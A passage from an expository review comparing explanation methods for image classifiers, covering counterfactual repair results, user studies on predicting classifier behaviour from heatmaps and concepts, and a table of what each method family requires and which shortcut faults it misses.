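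Delzer and Bender measured accuracy separately for each combination of class and shortcut, then averaged the results. For faces where the watermark's boldness matched the label in 98% of the training pictures, the average was 51.3% before any repair. CFKD raised it to 79.6%, the better of the two CAV methods to 68.7%, and retraining the last layer on a balanced sample to 57.5%. CFKD did best on six of the nine datasets and second best on two others, but it made no difference on one set of tissue images.

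These results make CFKD look somewhat better than it is. The judge was a second network trained on data without the shortcut, not a person, and an auditor with such data could train a sound classifier directly. Bender also helped develop CFKD. More importantly for the dispute, a method can repair a classifier well without being able to detect its fault. The CAV methods repaired many classifiers well, but only after someone had found the shortcut and labelled examples of it.

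### What people learn from explanations

The most direct way to compare explanations is to ask people to predict what a classifier will do. Colin and colleagues (2022), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, did this with more than a thousand online participants. The participants studied pictures together with the classifier's answers and, in most groups, heatmaps. They then predicted its answers for new pictures without any explanation. There were three scenarios:

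- The classifier told huskies from wolves with the help of the background, so participants had to discover a shortcut.
- The classifier sorted leaves, a task that is too hard for people without training.
- The classifier sorted ordinary photographs and made mistakes that participants had to anticipate.

Heatmaps helped in the husky and leaf scenarios, although the benefit depended on the method. They did not help in the scenario about mistakes. The husky result shows that people can use heatmaps to find a shortcut when it is visible and they see enough examples. This doesn't fit well with the 52% in the captioned-image experiment, possibly because those workers saw only four photographs at a time and had no chance to learn from the classifier's answers.

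Fel and colleagues tested CRAFT in the same three scenarios. It did significantly better than the heatmap methods in two of them, but not in the one about mistakes. This is the strongest result for concepts among studies of people, because this one measured correct predictions and only one scenario was about finding a shortcut. However, CRAFT also provides heatmaps for its concepts, so the result supports adding concepts to heatmaps more than replacing heatmaps with concepts.

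In the zebra study by Schrouff and colleagues, global concept scores helped participants predict the network's answers only when combined with scores for individual pictures. The study had no heatmap group, and none of its tasks was to find a fault.

To find out how many concepts people can handle, Ramaswamy and colleagues asked online participants to recognise concepts in photographs and to use concept explanations to predict a classifier's answer. As the lists grew longer, participants recognised a smaller share of the concepts that were present, and most preferred short explanations. The researchers recommend an upper limit of 32 concepts. Sparse autoencoders use far more, but the limit applies to what a person has to read. A program can search thousands of concepts and show a person the ten most important, though it may leave out one that she would have recognised as a fault.

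The people who judged Sun and colleagues' explanations and OCCAM's reports gave only preferences or ratings. These are weak evidence of whether people can detect faults, since people can be just as confident when they are wrong, as the workers in the captioned-image experiment were. An auditor should give much more weight to studies that count how often people make correct predictions or reject faulty classifiers.

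### What each family needs and misses

An auditor needs different things to start using each family of methods, and those requirements partly determine which faults she will miss.

| Family | Model access | Labels and edits | What it can report | Faults it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmaps pooled without names | Usually gradients or internal values | No labels or edits, but a person interprets the groups | Where the evidence lies, and groups of images with similar heatmaps | Shortcuts that change position, rare shortcuts, and effects that cover the whole picture |
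| Heatmaps averaged over named segments | Whatever the heatmap method needs | A list of names and a mask for each segment; no edits | Average influence and rank of each name | Anything off the list or without an outline, and colour or texture inside a segment |
| Removal of named segments | Outputs only | Names, masks and edited pictures | Label changes, drops in the score, and sets of segments that are enough for a prediction | Anything off the list, evidence from absence, and duplicate cues if the auditor removes one segment at a time |
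| Concepts defined by examples | Activations and gradients | Example pictures with and without the concept; no edits | Whether a concept raises or lowers a class score and, with some methods, by how much | Concepts that nobody tests, and concepts whose examples form several clusters |
| Concepts discovered in the model | Activations and the layers after them | No labels at first, but names afterwards; no edits | A ranked set of patterns and, with some methods, an unexplained remainder | Small or rare shortcuts that a filter discards, and shortcuts hidden under a misleading name |
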